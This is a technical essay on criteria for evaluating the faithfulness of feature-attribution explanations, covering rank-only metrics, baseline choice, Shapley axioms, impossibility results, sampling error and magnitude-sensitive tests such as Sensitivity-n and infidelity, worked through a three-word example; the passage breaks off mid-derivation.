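*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes three ways to read a list of scores: as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of the top features. Six of the eight faithfulness criteria it analyses use only ranked or selected features. That may be enough for someone who wants a shortlist, but a reader who takes 0.40 and 0.30 as amounts is relying on the first reading, which those six criteria do not test.

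### What rank-only tests miss

The standard metrics don't penalize adding a constant to every score. RISE, a method designed for images, scores a feature by the model's average output over randomly masked inputs in which that feature stays visible. Applied to the three words, with each of the other words kept with probability ½, it gives A 0.675, B 0.625 and C 0.50. In this example, each score is half the word's Shapley value plus 0.475, the average output over all eight texts. C looks about three quarters as important as A, although it never adds more than 0.05 to the output. The order is still A, B, C, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unchanged.

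*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows the same thing for any linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b with zero as the baseline. Occlusion gives feature i a score of wᵢxᵢ, while RISE gives it wᵢxᵢ/2 plus a constant. Both get the best possible deletion score. The paper also derives integrated gradients scores that are half the correct size, apparently because of an algebra mistake. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because halving every score doesn't change the order of the features.

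The standard metrics can also miss diffuse noise. Suppose a heatmap correctly gives an animal high scores but also scatters small positive scores over a background that the classifier ignores. The noise changes how the background pixels rank among themselves, but removing them in any order hardly affects the output, and a test that stops after 15% of the pixels may never reach them. The background would still look important to a person viewing the heatmap. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* includes magnitudes in the test, which could expose both faults.

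Near-ties cause the opposite problem, since a trivial error can lower the metric as much as a serious one. If A, B and C have scores of 0.401, 0.400 and 0.05, and sampling noise lowers A's score to 0.399, B moves into first place and comprehensiveness falls from 0.4125 to 0.3875. An explanation that scored A at 0.06 and B at 0.90 would also get 0.3875.

The size of the result can also mislead, because removing almost any words may damage the output. DeYoung and colleagues therefore reported results for random scores as a point of reference. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random scores. *ICE* (2026) compared ERASER's comprehensiveness, without such a reference, with its own test, which uses random tokens as a reference. Across 120 tests of explanations for ten language models' step-by-step reasoning, the verdicts differed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of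 those, only ERASER's was favourable. The 44% depends on the two pass marks chosen, but the paper also found that random tokens often scored nearly as high as the selected ones.

### Raw or absolute values

Before sorting the scores, a researcher has to decide how to treat negative ones. Suppose the words "innovative", "truly" and "cursory" contribute 0.40, 0.10 and −0.30 to a favourable prediction, and do not interact. Sorting by raw value puts "cursory" last because it supports the prediction least, while sorting by absolute value puts it second because it has the second-largest effect. Comprehensiveness is lower for the absolute order (0.175) than for the raw order (0.275) because removing a negative word early raises the output. Absolute order may still be better for someone who wants to know which words had the largest effects.

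Sorting by absolute value uses slightly more information than the ranks, because it depends on where zero lies. If we subtract 0.15 from the occlusion scores 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the raw order stays A, B, C, but C now comes first by absolute value. The sizes of the gaps between scores still matter only where they change the order by absolute value.

Negative scores also undermine insertion rank correlation, another value-agnostic test that Zhou and Shah examined. The test restores words from the least to the most important and checks whether the output rises steadily. When words are ranked by their signed scores, those that count against the prediction come back first, so a good explanation makes the output fall before it rises. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, random explanations did best, at 0.599, while the real methods scored between 0.342 and 0.521. Leaving out features with negative scores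 does not fix the test, because an explainer could usually get a perfect result by subtracting a constant from every score so that only its top feature stayed non-negative.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) compared 23 attribution methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested both raw and absolute values. They divided each photograph into 16 patches, blanked out one patch at a time, and recorded the drop in the logit for the correct class. They then added up the pixel scores in each patch and calculated the Spearman correlation between these totals and the drops. The magnitudes of the pixel scores affect each patch's total, but the correlation discards the magnitudes of the totals by converting them to ranks.

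Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier on images, half of which had a random patch missing, so that the blank patches in the test would resemble its training data. For comparison, they also ran the single-patch test without fine-tuning, and an incremental test that deletes more and more of the image. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with the raw value first and the absolute value second. Higher values are better.

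| Method | One patch, fine-tuned | One patch, not fine-tuned | Incremental deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.255 / 0.125 | 0.261 / 0.209 | 0.198 / 0.273 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 / 0.111 | 0.208 / 0.174 | 0.162 / 0.264 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.049 / 0.073 | 0.090 / 0.164 | 0.224 / 0.286 |
| Input × gradient | 0.070 / 0.103 | 0.056 / 0.146 | 0.124 / 0.242 |
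| Input × gradient, smoothed | −0.005 / 0.065 | −0.006 / 0.155 | 0.188 / 0.274 |

Incremental deletion favours absolute values for all five methods, in line with earlier research. The single-patch tests favour raw values for the two strongest methods and absolute values for the other three. Hesse and colleagues write that raw values "often outperform" absolute ones, which somewhat overstates a result found for two methods out of five, though users would be most likely to choose those two. The two kinds of test differ in how much of the image is missing. Fine-tuning does not explain the reversal, which also appears without it.

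A further experiment supports this explanation. Incremental tests normally use the scores calculated for the intact image throughout. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated the scores after each deletion, the raw versions of input × gradient and of both unsmoothed forms of integrated gradients performed best. They suggest that the sign of a score is informative for small changes to the image, while its absolute size matters more for large ones. This remains a hypothesis, but a result in favour of absolute values may depend on how the test deletes features.

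### How the baseline changes the verdict

Every test in this section needs a baseline, a replacement for the removed feature. Picard and colleagues examined how much the choice of baseline affects the ranking of more than a dozen attribution methods on ImageNet. They used deletion and insertion with 11 baselines, including black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and changes to the image's frequency spectrum. The main experiment used 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50, and a second used 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer with nine baselines.

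The ranking of methods under deletion varied greatly with the baseline for both models, so a researcher could make a preferred method look better by choosing a suitable baseline. Insertion gave a more stable ranking for the ResNet-50 and a somewhat less stable one for the transformer.

Insertion's ranking of methods may be stable because it mostly reflects how the model handles strange images, so the stability is not necessarily a good sign. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was for the model by its distance from the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Insertion starts with an image that is entirely baseline, so the methods that restore something recognisable in the fewest steps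 do best.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives a metric called symmetric relevance gain, which is essentially the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency that Zhou and Shah's explainer optimises. Picard and colleagues found that this metric's ranking of 12 methods still changed across ten baselines, although other researchers had found the metric stable.

A linear model shows why the baseline matters. Setting feature i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best deletion order sorts the features by that product. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, whatever the value of xᵢ, so the best order depends on the weights alone. Picard and colleagues conclude that occlusion and integrated gradients are optimal for the zero baseline and the plain gradient is optimal for the noise baseline. The second result needs correcting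 because their noise lies between 0 and 1 and so raises each feature on average. The reverse of the gradient's order therefore gets the lowest deletion score. The gradient would be optimal if the noise lowered the features instead. Their main point still holds, because the baseline determines whether the best order depends on wᵢxᵢ or only on wᵢ.

No existing baseline in the study both removed information well and kept the images normal. Those that removed the most also produced the strangest images, and the classifier confidently assigned classes even to images containing only the baseline. Filling the gaps with a generative model can restore the information that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace the snow with more snow, and removing it will appear to have no effect. Picard and colleagues propose generating a baseline image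 for each model, chosen to bring the activity in the model's second-to-last layer close to zero. This improved the trade-off, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

Fine-tuning may be a more promising solution. When Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested their models with black, random or blurred patches, the rankings of methods correlated at 0.96 or higher with the ranking for black patches. But the test then evaluates explanations of a slightly different model. The fine-tuned ResNet-50's probability for the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original and a different type of network.

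Magnitude-aware tests that remove features have the same problem, and can be more sensitive to it. Suppose that replacing A with a placeholder, instead of deleting it, leaves an output of 0.60 rather than 0.55. The losses for A, B and C are then 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Their order is the same, so deletion rank correlation is still 1 for all four lists of scores. But A's loss is now 1.5 times B's instead of twice.

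## Principles proposed for the numbers, and where they conflict

Researchers have proposed many candidates for the guiding principles that Zhou and Shah thought the field lacked. The best known date from 1953, when the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. The principles constrain different properties of the scores, and it may be impossible to satisfy them all when features interact.

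### Eight conditions on the scores

In the table, aᵢ is the score of feature i, and v(S) is again the output above baseline when only the features in S are present. An "effect" is any change in output that the user chooses to measure, such as the drop when we remove the feature.

| Principle | Condition | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Σ aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′) | the total |
| Zero for no effect | aᵢ = 0 if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S | the zero |
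| Symmetry | aᵢ = aⱼ if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j | ties |
| Linearity | aᵢ(v + w) = aᵢ(v) + aᵢ(w) | how scores for two models combine |
| Proportionality | aᵢ = k × effect of i, with the same positive k for all features | the ratios |
| Correct sign | aᵢ has the same sign as the effect of i | the direction |
| Comparability across inputs | aᵢ is at least as high for input x as for input y if i contributes at least as much for x in every combination | the order of one feature's scores across inputs |
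| Precision | the gap between aᵢ and aⱼ exceeds about twice its standard error | which differences a user can rely on |

Completeness, the zero condition, symmetry and linearity are the axioms of the Shapley value. *TopoSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to topological deep learning, lists all four and calls completeness by its game-theory name, efficiency.

Completeness requires the scores for the three words to sum to 0.75, which rules out scores that are all ten times too large. But this is one equation with three unknowns, so scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 satisfy it, as do 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, which reverse the order.

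The zero condition applies to a feature that never changes the output, whichever other features are present. If we add such a word, D, it should score 0, but RISE would give it 0.475, the average output over the original eight texts. The condition doesn't cover a redundant word, because that word affects the output once its duplicates are gone.

Symmetry rules out scoring words by their gains in one fixed order. If A and B each added 0.60 alone and they added 0.70 together, they would be interchangeable, but adding the words in the order A, B, C would give A a score of 0.60 and B a score of 0.10.

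*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* introduces proportionality under the name proportional sensitivity. The principle fixes the ratios between scores and leaves the unit open. It also leaves open which effect counts, and the effects of removing A, B and C from the full text have different ratios from their effects on the empty text. (The paper's own metric uses the changes in output as features return or disappear in order of score.)

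The correct sign can have the same ambiguity. All three words raise the output in every combination, so only positive scores pass. But if a feature raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others, the correct sign depends on the combination.

Comparability across inputs has received less formal attention. The nearest property in the survey by Subhash and colleagues is homogeneity, which concerns whether explanations are equally good, for instance equally faithful, for different groups of inputs. It does not require scores for different inputs to share a scale. The condition in the table adapts strong monotonicity, a principle from game theory that compares one player's scores in two games. Common ways of displaying scores violate this condition. Suppose income contributes 0.20 to one loan applicant's prediction and 0.02 to another's. The top feature contributes 0.40 for the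 first applicant, and income is the top feature for the second. If the software divides each applicant's scores by the largest one, income gets 0.5 for the first applicant and 1 for the second, although it contributed more to the first prediction.

### Shapley's uniqueness theorem

Shapley proved that, for a given v, only the Shapley value satisfies all four Shapley axioms. The three-word example shows why if we treat each of the four terms in the earlier formula, 0.60a + 0.50b + 0.05c − 0.40ab, as a separate model.

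| Term | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 when A is present | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 when B is present | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.05 when C is present | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.40 when A and B are both present | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

In the first row, B and C do nothing, so the zero condition gives them 0 and completeness gives A the whole 0.60. The next two rows work the same way. In the fourth, C does nothing, A and B are interchangeable, and the scores must add up to −0.40, so A and B get −0.20 each. Linearity then requires us to add up each column to get that feature's score. Any table of outputs splits into terms like these, one for each set of features, so the proof works for any number of features.

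Other sets of axioms lead to the same result. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) uses completeness, symmetry and strong monotonicity, without assuming linearity.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) questions whether any of the theorem's axioms except completeness is a good reason to choose a method of explanation, and describes two broad families of alternatives that are also complete. One family divides each interaction among the features involved, using weights that sum to 1. If B takes three quarters of the overlap, the scores are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, which still add up to 0.75, but A's score is now 2.5 times B's instead of 1.33 times. Symmetry doesn't directly forbid this, because A and B have different effects on their own. Symmetry forces an equal split only because linearity lets us treat the overlap as a separate model.

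Someone who accepts all four axioms still has to choose v. Suppose again that the empty text has a probability of 0.20. If v measures log-odds instead of probability, the Shapley values become 2.24, 1.65 and 0.44. Each list of values satisfies every axiom for its own v, but A's score is eight times C's when v measures probability and five times C's when it measures log-odds.

The scores also depend on how absent features are represented. Sarpong and Commey explain that the interventional and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent. In the earlier case of two identical columns, the conditional version gave a score of ½ to a column that the model ignored. This doesn't violate the zero condition, because that condition applies to v, not to the model, and the ignored column does change v.

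*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes two papers from 2020 that raised this kind of problem. Sundararajan and Najmi brought several versions of the Shapley value into one framework and gave an example where SHAP and integrated gradients differ, with no clear way to tell which is correct. Kumar and colleagues gave simple cases in which exact SHAP scores conflict with human intuition. The uniqueness theorem can't settle such disputes, because each version has its own v and its own unique scores.

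### Removal effects against completeness

Two principles that a reader might reasonably expect scores to satisfy can conflict. One is that a word's score equals the loss when we delete the word, and the other is that the scores add up to the whole output. In the example, the losses sum to 0.35 instead of 0.75, because the overlap between A and B remains in the output when we delete only one of them. The sum can also be too large. For the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the losses sum to 2.

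Proportionality is a weaker requirement than equality, so rescaling can sometimes help. Multiplying the three losses by 0.75/0.35 gives scores of 0.43, 0.21 and 0.11, which are complete and proportional to the removal effects. However, C now scores 0.11 although it adds exactly 0.05 to every text, and the Shapley axioms would give it 0.05. Rescaling also fails if every word is redundant. When any one of three words of praise is enough to produce the full output, each removal effect is zero, so the rescaled scores are also zero and can't add up to the total.

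Which condition is best to give up depends on what the scores are for. An editor who wants to know what will happen after deleting a word needs the removal effects, not their sum. An insurer who has to account for every part of a premium needs completeness, and must accept that a score may not match the effect of any single change to the input.

Another solution is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes grouped attributions instead. In the example, A and B together get 0.70 and C gets 0.05. Removing the pair from the full text lowers the output by 0.70, and adding it to the empty text raises the output by 0.70. The scores for the pair and C sum to 0.75, so the conflict disappears. However, A and B no longer have separate scores.

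### What complete and linear scores reveal about the model

People often use scores to infer how the output would respond if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose authors took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that inferences of this kind are not generally valid for any method that is both complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. (Their version of linearity is weaker than Shapley's. It requires only that, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get alone.)

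They treat the inference as a statistical test. A user sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The specificity of the test is its lowest chance of being right among models where the first hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the lowest chance among models where the second is true. Under two assumptions, every test satisfies

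specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the scores and flipping a coin gives ½ for both, which reaches this limit, so in the worst case using the scores is no better than guessing.

The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

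Three models with one feature illustrate the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first model is F(x) = x. The second rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls along the line 2 − x. The third rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.8 and stays there. All three output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1. But a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the output of the first model, lowers that of the second and has no effect on the third. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model in the class has both.

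The theorem as stated doesn't cover words that are either present or absent, but a similar problem arises for them. Suppose a second model of the three-word text has no interactions, so A, B and C always add 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05. Its Shapley values are the same as the original model's, but deleting A lowers its output by 0.40, compared with 0.20 in the original.

Some papers misreport the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP satisfies both, and the theorem concerns the consequences of doing so.

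A worst-case result does not show how often the inference fails for ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues give one average-case result, for models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They state that a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope for 25% to 50% of such models. This range is correct when the baseline averages zero, but the proposition omits that condition. A single baseline of 0.8 with n = 2 meets the stated conditions, yet the signs disagree for only about 2% of models.

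Their experiments are better evidence about practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would give a higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. The sensitivity judgement used only the absolute size of the score, so it tested magnitude directly. The researchers found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

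SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On some tabular datasets, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. These questions concern small changes around the input, which suits local methods. SHAP and integrated gradients instead compare the input with a baseline that may be far away. The results show that a large SHAP score is weak evidence of local sensitivity, but not that the score divides the output incorrectly.

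Several approaches avoid the theorem's limits. All the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover the behaviour of a linear model. For sufficiently small changes to the input, the gradient gives a perfect answer, provided it exists. For larger changes, a user can skip the scores and run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to a group of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steep the model can be, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

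### Scores for features that cannot change the prediction

A related dispute concerns what a score of zero should mean. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by Huang and Marques-Silva, argues that exact Shapley values can give zero to a feature that matters and a larger score to one that doesn't. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1:

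| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input is (1, 1) and the prediction is 1. In their terms, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction. Here x₁ = 1 guarantees it whatever the value of x₂, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

SHAP's value function averages the output over the unknown features. With all four inputs equally likely, the average is 0.75 when we know neither feature, 1 when we know x₁, 1.25 when we know x₂, and 1 when we know both. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output by 0.25, and learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Learning x₂ first raises the expected output by 0.50, and learning it second doesn't change it, so x₂ gets all the credit, with a value of 0.25, even though it is irrelevant.

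The arithmetic is correct, but a score of 0 is often misread as meaning that a feature has no effect. The zero axiom guarantees only that a feature with no effect scores 0. Here x₁ scores 0 because its two effects cancel out. Whether the scores are wrong is a separate question. They add up to 0.25, the difference between this prediction and the average, and x₂ helps account for that difference because SHAP also considers inputs where x₁ is 0. The scores also depend on the baseline. With the single baseline (0, 0), they are 0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which again favours the irrelevant feature. With (0, 1), they are −0.5 and 0.

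Early examples used only yes-or-no classifiers. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extended them to features and predictions with more than two values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) also describes a continuous model in which the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one 0.5. It quotes a defence that cites SHAP's demonstrated effectiveness and its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and replies that popularity can't establish rigour. The defence also doesn't explain what a score of zero means.

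The three researchers blame SHAP's value function, not Shapley's formula. Their corrected value function sets v(S) to 1 if the current values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. They prove that under this definition a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

This correction discards the size of the output. In the three-word example, when the prediction is the class "favourable", with the cut-off at a probability of 0.5, either A or B alone guarantees it. The corrected scores are then ½ for A, ½ for B and 0 for C, although C always adds 0.05 to the probability. When the prediction is the exact probability, all three words are needed to guarantee it, and each gets ⅓. These scores are shares of the power to guarantee a result, so they don't measure how much of the output a word supplies.

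The corrected scores can be much harder to compute. For some families of classifiers, ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time but the corrected ones are NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tested a change that requires less computation, which is to run the usual SHAP software on a model that outputs only whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees from their earlier counterexamples, ordinary SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. The trees were chosen to show the problem, so 43 in 112 is not an estimate of how often it occurs in practice. The modified version also lacks the corrected scores' guarantee about zeros.

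On ordinary datasets, the corrected and standard scores can rank features very differently. In the 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under each score, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 for handwritten digits. Because the two kinds of score measure different things, low agreement doesn't show which is more useful.

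### Differences smaller than the error

Software usually estimates SHAP and LIME scores from a sample of feature combinations, so part of the difference between two scores may be noise. Suppose we estimate the Shapley values of A, B and C by adding the words in random orders. A gains 0.50 more than B when A comes before B, and 0.30 less when B comes before A. The average difference is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.40, so its standard error after m orders is 0.40/√m. We need 64 orders for the difference to be twice its standard error. With 16 orders, we would rank B above A about 10% of the time and find a tie about 12% of the time.

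Checking completeness cannot reveal this error, because the gains in every order add up to 0.75, so the estimates do too, however few orders we use. In Patel's experiment with age bands, the SHAP scores likewise added up to the output almost exactly in every condition, because the software forces them to. With five or more age bands, the change in LIME's scores was no larger than the variation between runs on the same data, so a user could not have detected the change by comparing two single runs.

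Earlier work found the same problem in LIME. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a test in which LIME explained one breast cancer prediction 100 times, using 1,000 artificial data points each time. Only three features consistently appeared in the top five. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) applies formal tests to SHAP and LIME rankings for neural networks trained on five tabular datasets. With the error rate set at 5%, the tests failed to verify the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of inputs. The top feature was not necessarily wrong in those cases, because two features may be almost equally important.

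Importance scores can also vary when the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues show that when two features are strongly correlated, retraining with a different random seed can reverse their ranking by average importance across many predictions. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Each explanation may be correct for its own model, so this instability matters mainly for conclusions about the data or a training procedure.

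Their theoretical analysis of gradient-boosted trees gives the dominant of two equally useful features with correlation ρ a score 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's. At a correlation of 0.9, that is more than five times. They found that a correction factor on ρ² fits real models better. In a random forest, the gap shrinks as the number of trees grows. So a large ratio between the scores of two correlated features may reflect the type of model and chance in training, even though the features are equally informative.

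They propose averaging the scores over several models and reporting a tie when the remaining difference is too small. If the typical gap between two features is Δ and its standard deviation across models is σ, they recommend at least 2.71σ²/Δ² models. For normally distributed scores, this keeps the chance of reversing the pair at about 5%. A gap half the size of the standard deviation would need 11 models. Scores with error bars are more informative here than a strict ranking, because they can show that two features are nearly equal, while the ranking has to put one first.

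### Axioms for methods and tests for numbers

Sarpong and Commey value axioms because a statement such as "integrated gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method, so it holds for every dataset. For the same reason, axioms are of limited use to someone who already has a list of scores. Linearity, for instance, relates the scores that a method gives for different models, so a single list such as 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 can neither satisfy nor violate it.

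Other principles do apply to a single list, whatever method produced it. The table shows whether four lists for the three-word example satisfy them, including the evenly spaced scores that a search over rankings might return.

| Scores for A, B, C | Sum to 0.75 | Proportional to removal effects | C scores the 0.05 it always adds | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 (occlusion) | no | yes | yes | yes |
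| 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 (Shapley) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 0.43, 0.21, 0.11 (rescaled occlusion) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3, 2, 1 (ranks) | no | no | no | yes |

Zhou and Shah's complaint is about this second use, because they needed a way to judge any numbers someone might attach to the order from their search. The axioms of the Shapley value don't provide one, except by replacing the numbers with Shapley values for some chosen v. Completeness is a weak test because it only compares the sum of the scores with the effect of removing all the features at once. A list of scores can pass and still be badly wrong about every smaller change.

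## Metrics that ask whether the scores predict changes in output

A stricter test than completeness would compare many sums of scores with changes in output. If words A and B score 0.40 and 0.30, removing A should lower the output by 0.40, removing both should lower it by 0.70, and so on for every set of words. This test treats the scores as predictions, so its result depends on their magnitudes.

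Researchers proposed three tests of whether scores predict changes in output between 2017 and 2020, before Zhou and Shah's complaint about magnitudes. None of the six metrics that Zhou and Shah examined is of this kind. The three tests did not settle the question, because two use correlations, which ignore much of the magnitude, and the third favours different scores depending on which sets of features we remove.

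### Sensitivity-n

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a property called Sensitivity-n. A list of scores has it if, for every set R of n features,

Σ aᵢ (for i in R) = F(x) − F(x without R)

This condition is the same as completeness when n is the total number of features, and it requires each score to equal the feature's occlusion score when n is 1. The table compares the actual losses in the three-word example with two forecasts.

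| Words removed | Actual loss | Sum of occlusion scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A, B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| A, C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| B, C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 and the Shapley values satisfy Sensitivity-3, but neither satisfies Sensitivity-2. No list of scores can satisfy all three, because Sensitivity-1 requires scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which predict a loss of 0.30 when A and B are removed together, and the actual loss is 0.70. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

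They therefore measured how close each method comes to satisfying the property. For each input and each n, they removed 100 random sets of n features and calculated the Pearson correlation between the sum of each set's scores and the resulting change in output. They averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per dataset, with n ranging from one feature to about 80% of them. The models classified handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews.

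Occlusion did best for the smallest sets, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. For larger sets, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, which is usually a fast approximation to it. Similarly, in an earlier experiment on digits, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the output faster at first, but integrated gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. On a very shallow classifier of film reviews, all the methods agreed and had almost perfect correlations for nearly every set size, which suggests that each word contributed independently.

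### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turned the same idea into a single metric by fixing the size of the sets:

corr over sets S of size n ( Σ aᵢ (for i in S), F(x) − F(x with S set to the baseline) )

They tested six methods on two small tabular datasets and on hospital records from the MIMIC database. On the small datasets, SHAP had the highest correlation, between 0.60 and 0.68. On the hospital records, the winner changed with each combination of set size and baseline:

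| Features replaced | Replaced with | Best method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | zero | DeepLIFT | 0.84 |
| 10 | average value | Shapley values estimated by sampling | 0.58 |
| 20 | zero | integrated gradients | 0.68 |
| 20 | average value | gradient | 0.63 |

These figures call for some caution because the paper mentions only 17 features for the hospital records and doesn't explain how 20 could be replaced. Judging by their description of the experiment, Bhatt and colleagues also seem to have drawn one random set for each data point and calculated the correlation across data points, whereas their definition uses many sets for a single input.

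### What a correlation ignores

Bhatt and colleagues want the change in output to be proportional to the sum of the scores, but a correlation doesn't test for proportionality. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. So does adding a constant c to every score, because every set has n members, so every sum rises by nc. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores can affect the result.

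RISE's scores for the three words are half the Shapley values plus a constant, so they get exactly the same correlations as the Shapley values. Pooling sets of different sizes would reveal the added constant, because it contributes more to the sums for larger sets, but pooling still wouldn't reveal a wrong unit.

The three-word example also shows how much depends on the size of the sets:

| Scores for A, B, C | One word removed | Two words removed |
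|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 (occlusion) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 (Shapley) | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.60, 0.50, 0.05 (each word alone) | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 (gains in the order A, B, C) | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 3, 2, 1 (ranks) | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The correlation is perfect for occlusion when we remove one word, and for scoring each word alone when we remove two, because one word then remains. The ranks 3, 2, 1 have the highest average over the two columns, 0.96, although they give only the order of the words. Each correlation here uses only three points, so high values are easy to get, and a longer text would separate the lists better. But a high faithfulness correlation is not enough to show that the magnitudes are right.

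The correlation can't test completeness either, because calculating a correlation requires at least two different sets of removed features, and there is only one way to remove all the features.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error, partly because a correlation is harder to optimise. Let I be a random change to the input. The infidelity of a list of scores is

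E[ ( Σ Iᵢaᵢ − (F(x) − F(x − I)) )² ]

Lower values are better. For numerical features, aᵢ is a slope, so Iᵢaᵢ is the predicted effect of changing the feature by Iᵢ. For deleted words, we can set Iᵢ to 1 if word i is removed and 0 if it stays, so the first term is the sum of the removed words' scores. Scores that are ten times too large make the predicted effects ten times too large, and adding a constant to each score also changes the error.

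Infidelity is a quadratic function of the scores, so we can find the best scores directly. Write Δ for the actual change in output. Setting the derivative with respect to each score to zero gives

E[I Iᵀ] a = E[I Δ], so a = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I Δ]

This is the formula for a least-squares regression without an intercept. Zhou and Shah suggested gradient descent for metrics that depend on the values, but left it to future work. Minimizing infidelity only requires solving linear equations, provided the changes to the input vary enough for the matrix to have an inverse. If we always removed A and B together, for example, many pairs of scores for them would be equally good.

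In the three-word example, suppose that all eight removal sets are equally likely, including the empty set. Each word is missing in four of them, and each pair of words is missing together in two. The actual losses add up to 1.90 over the sets that include A, 1.70 over those that include B and 1.20 over those that include C. The equations are

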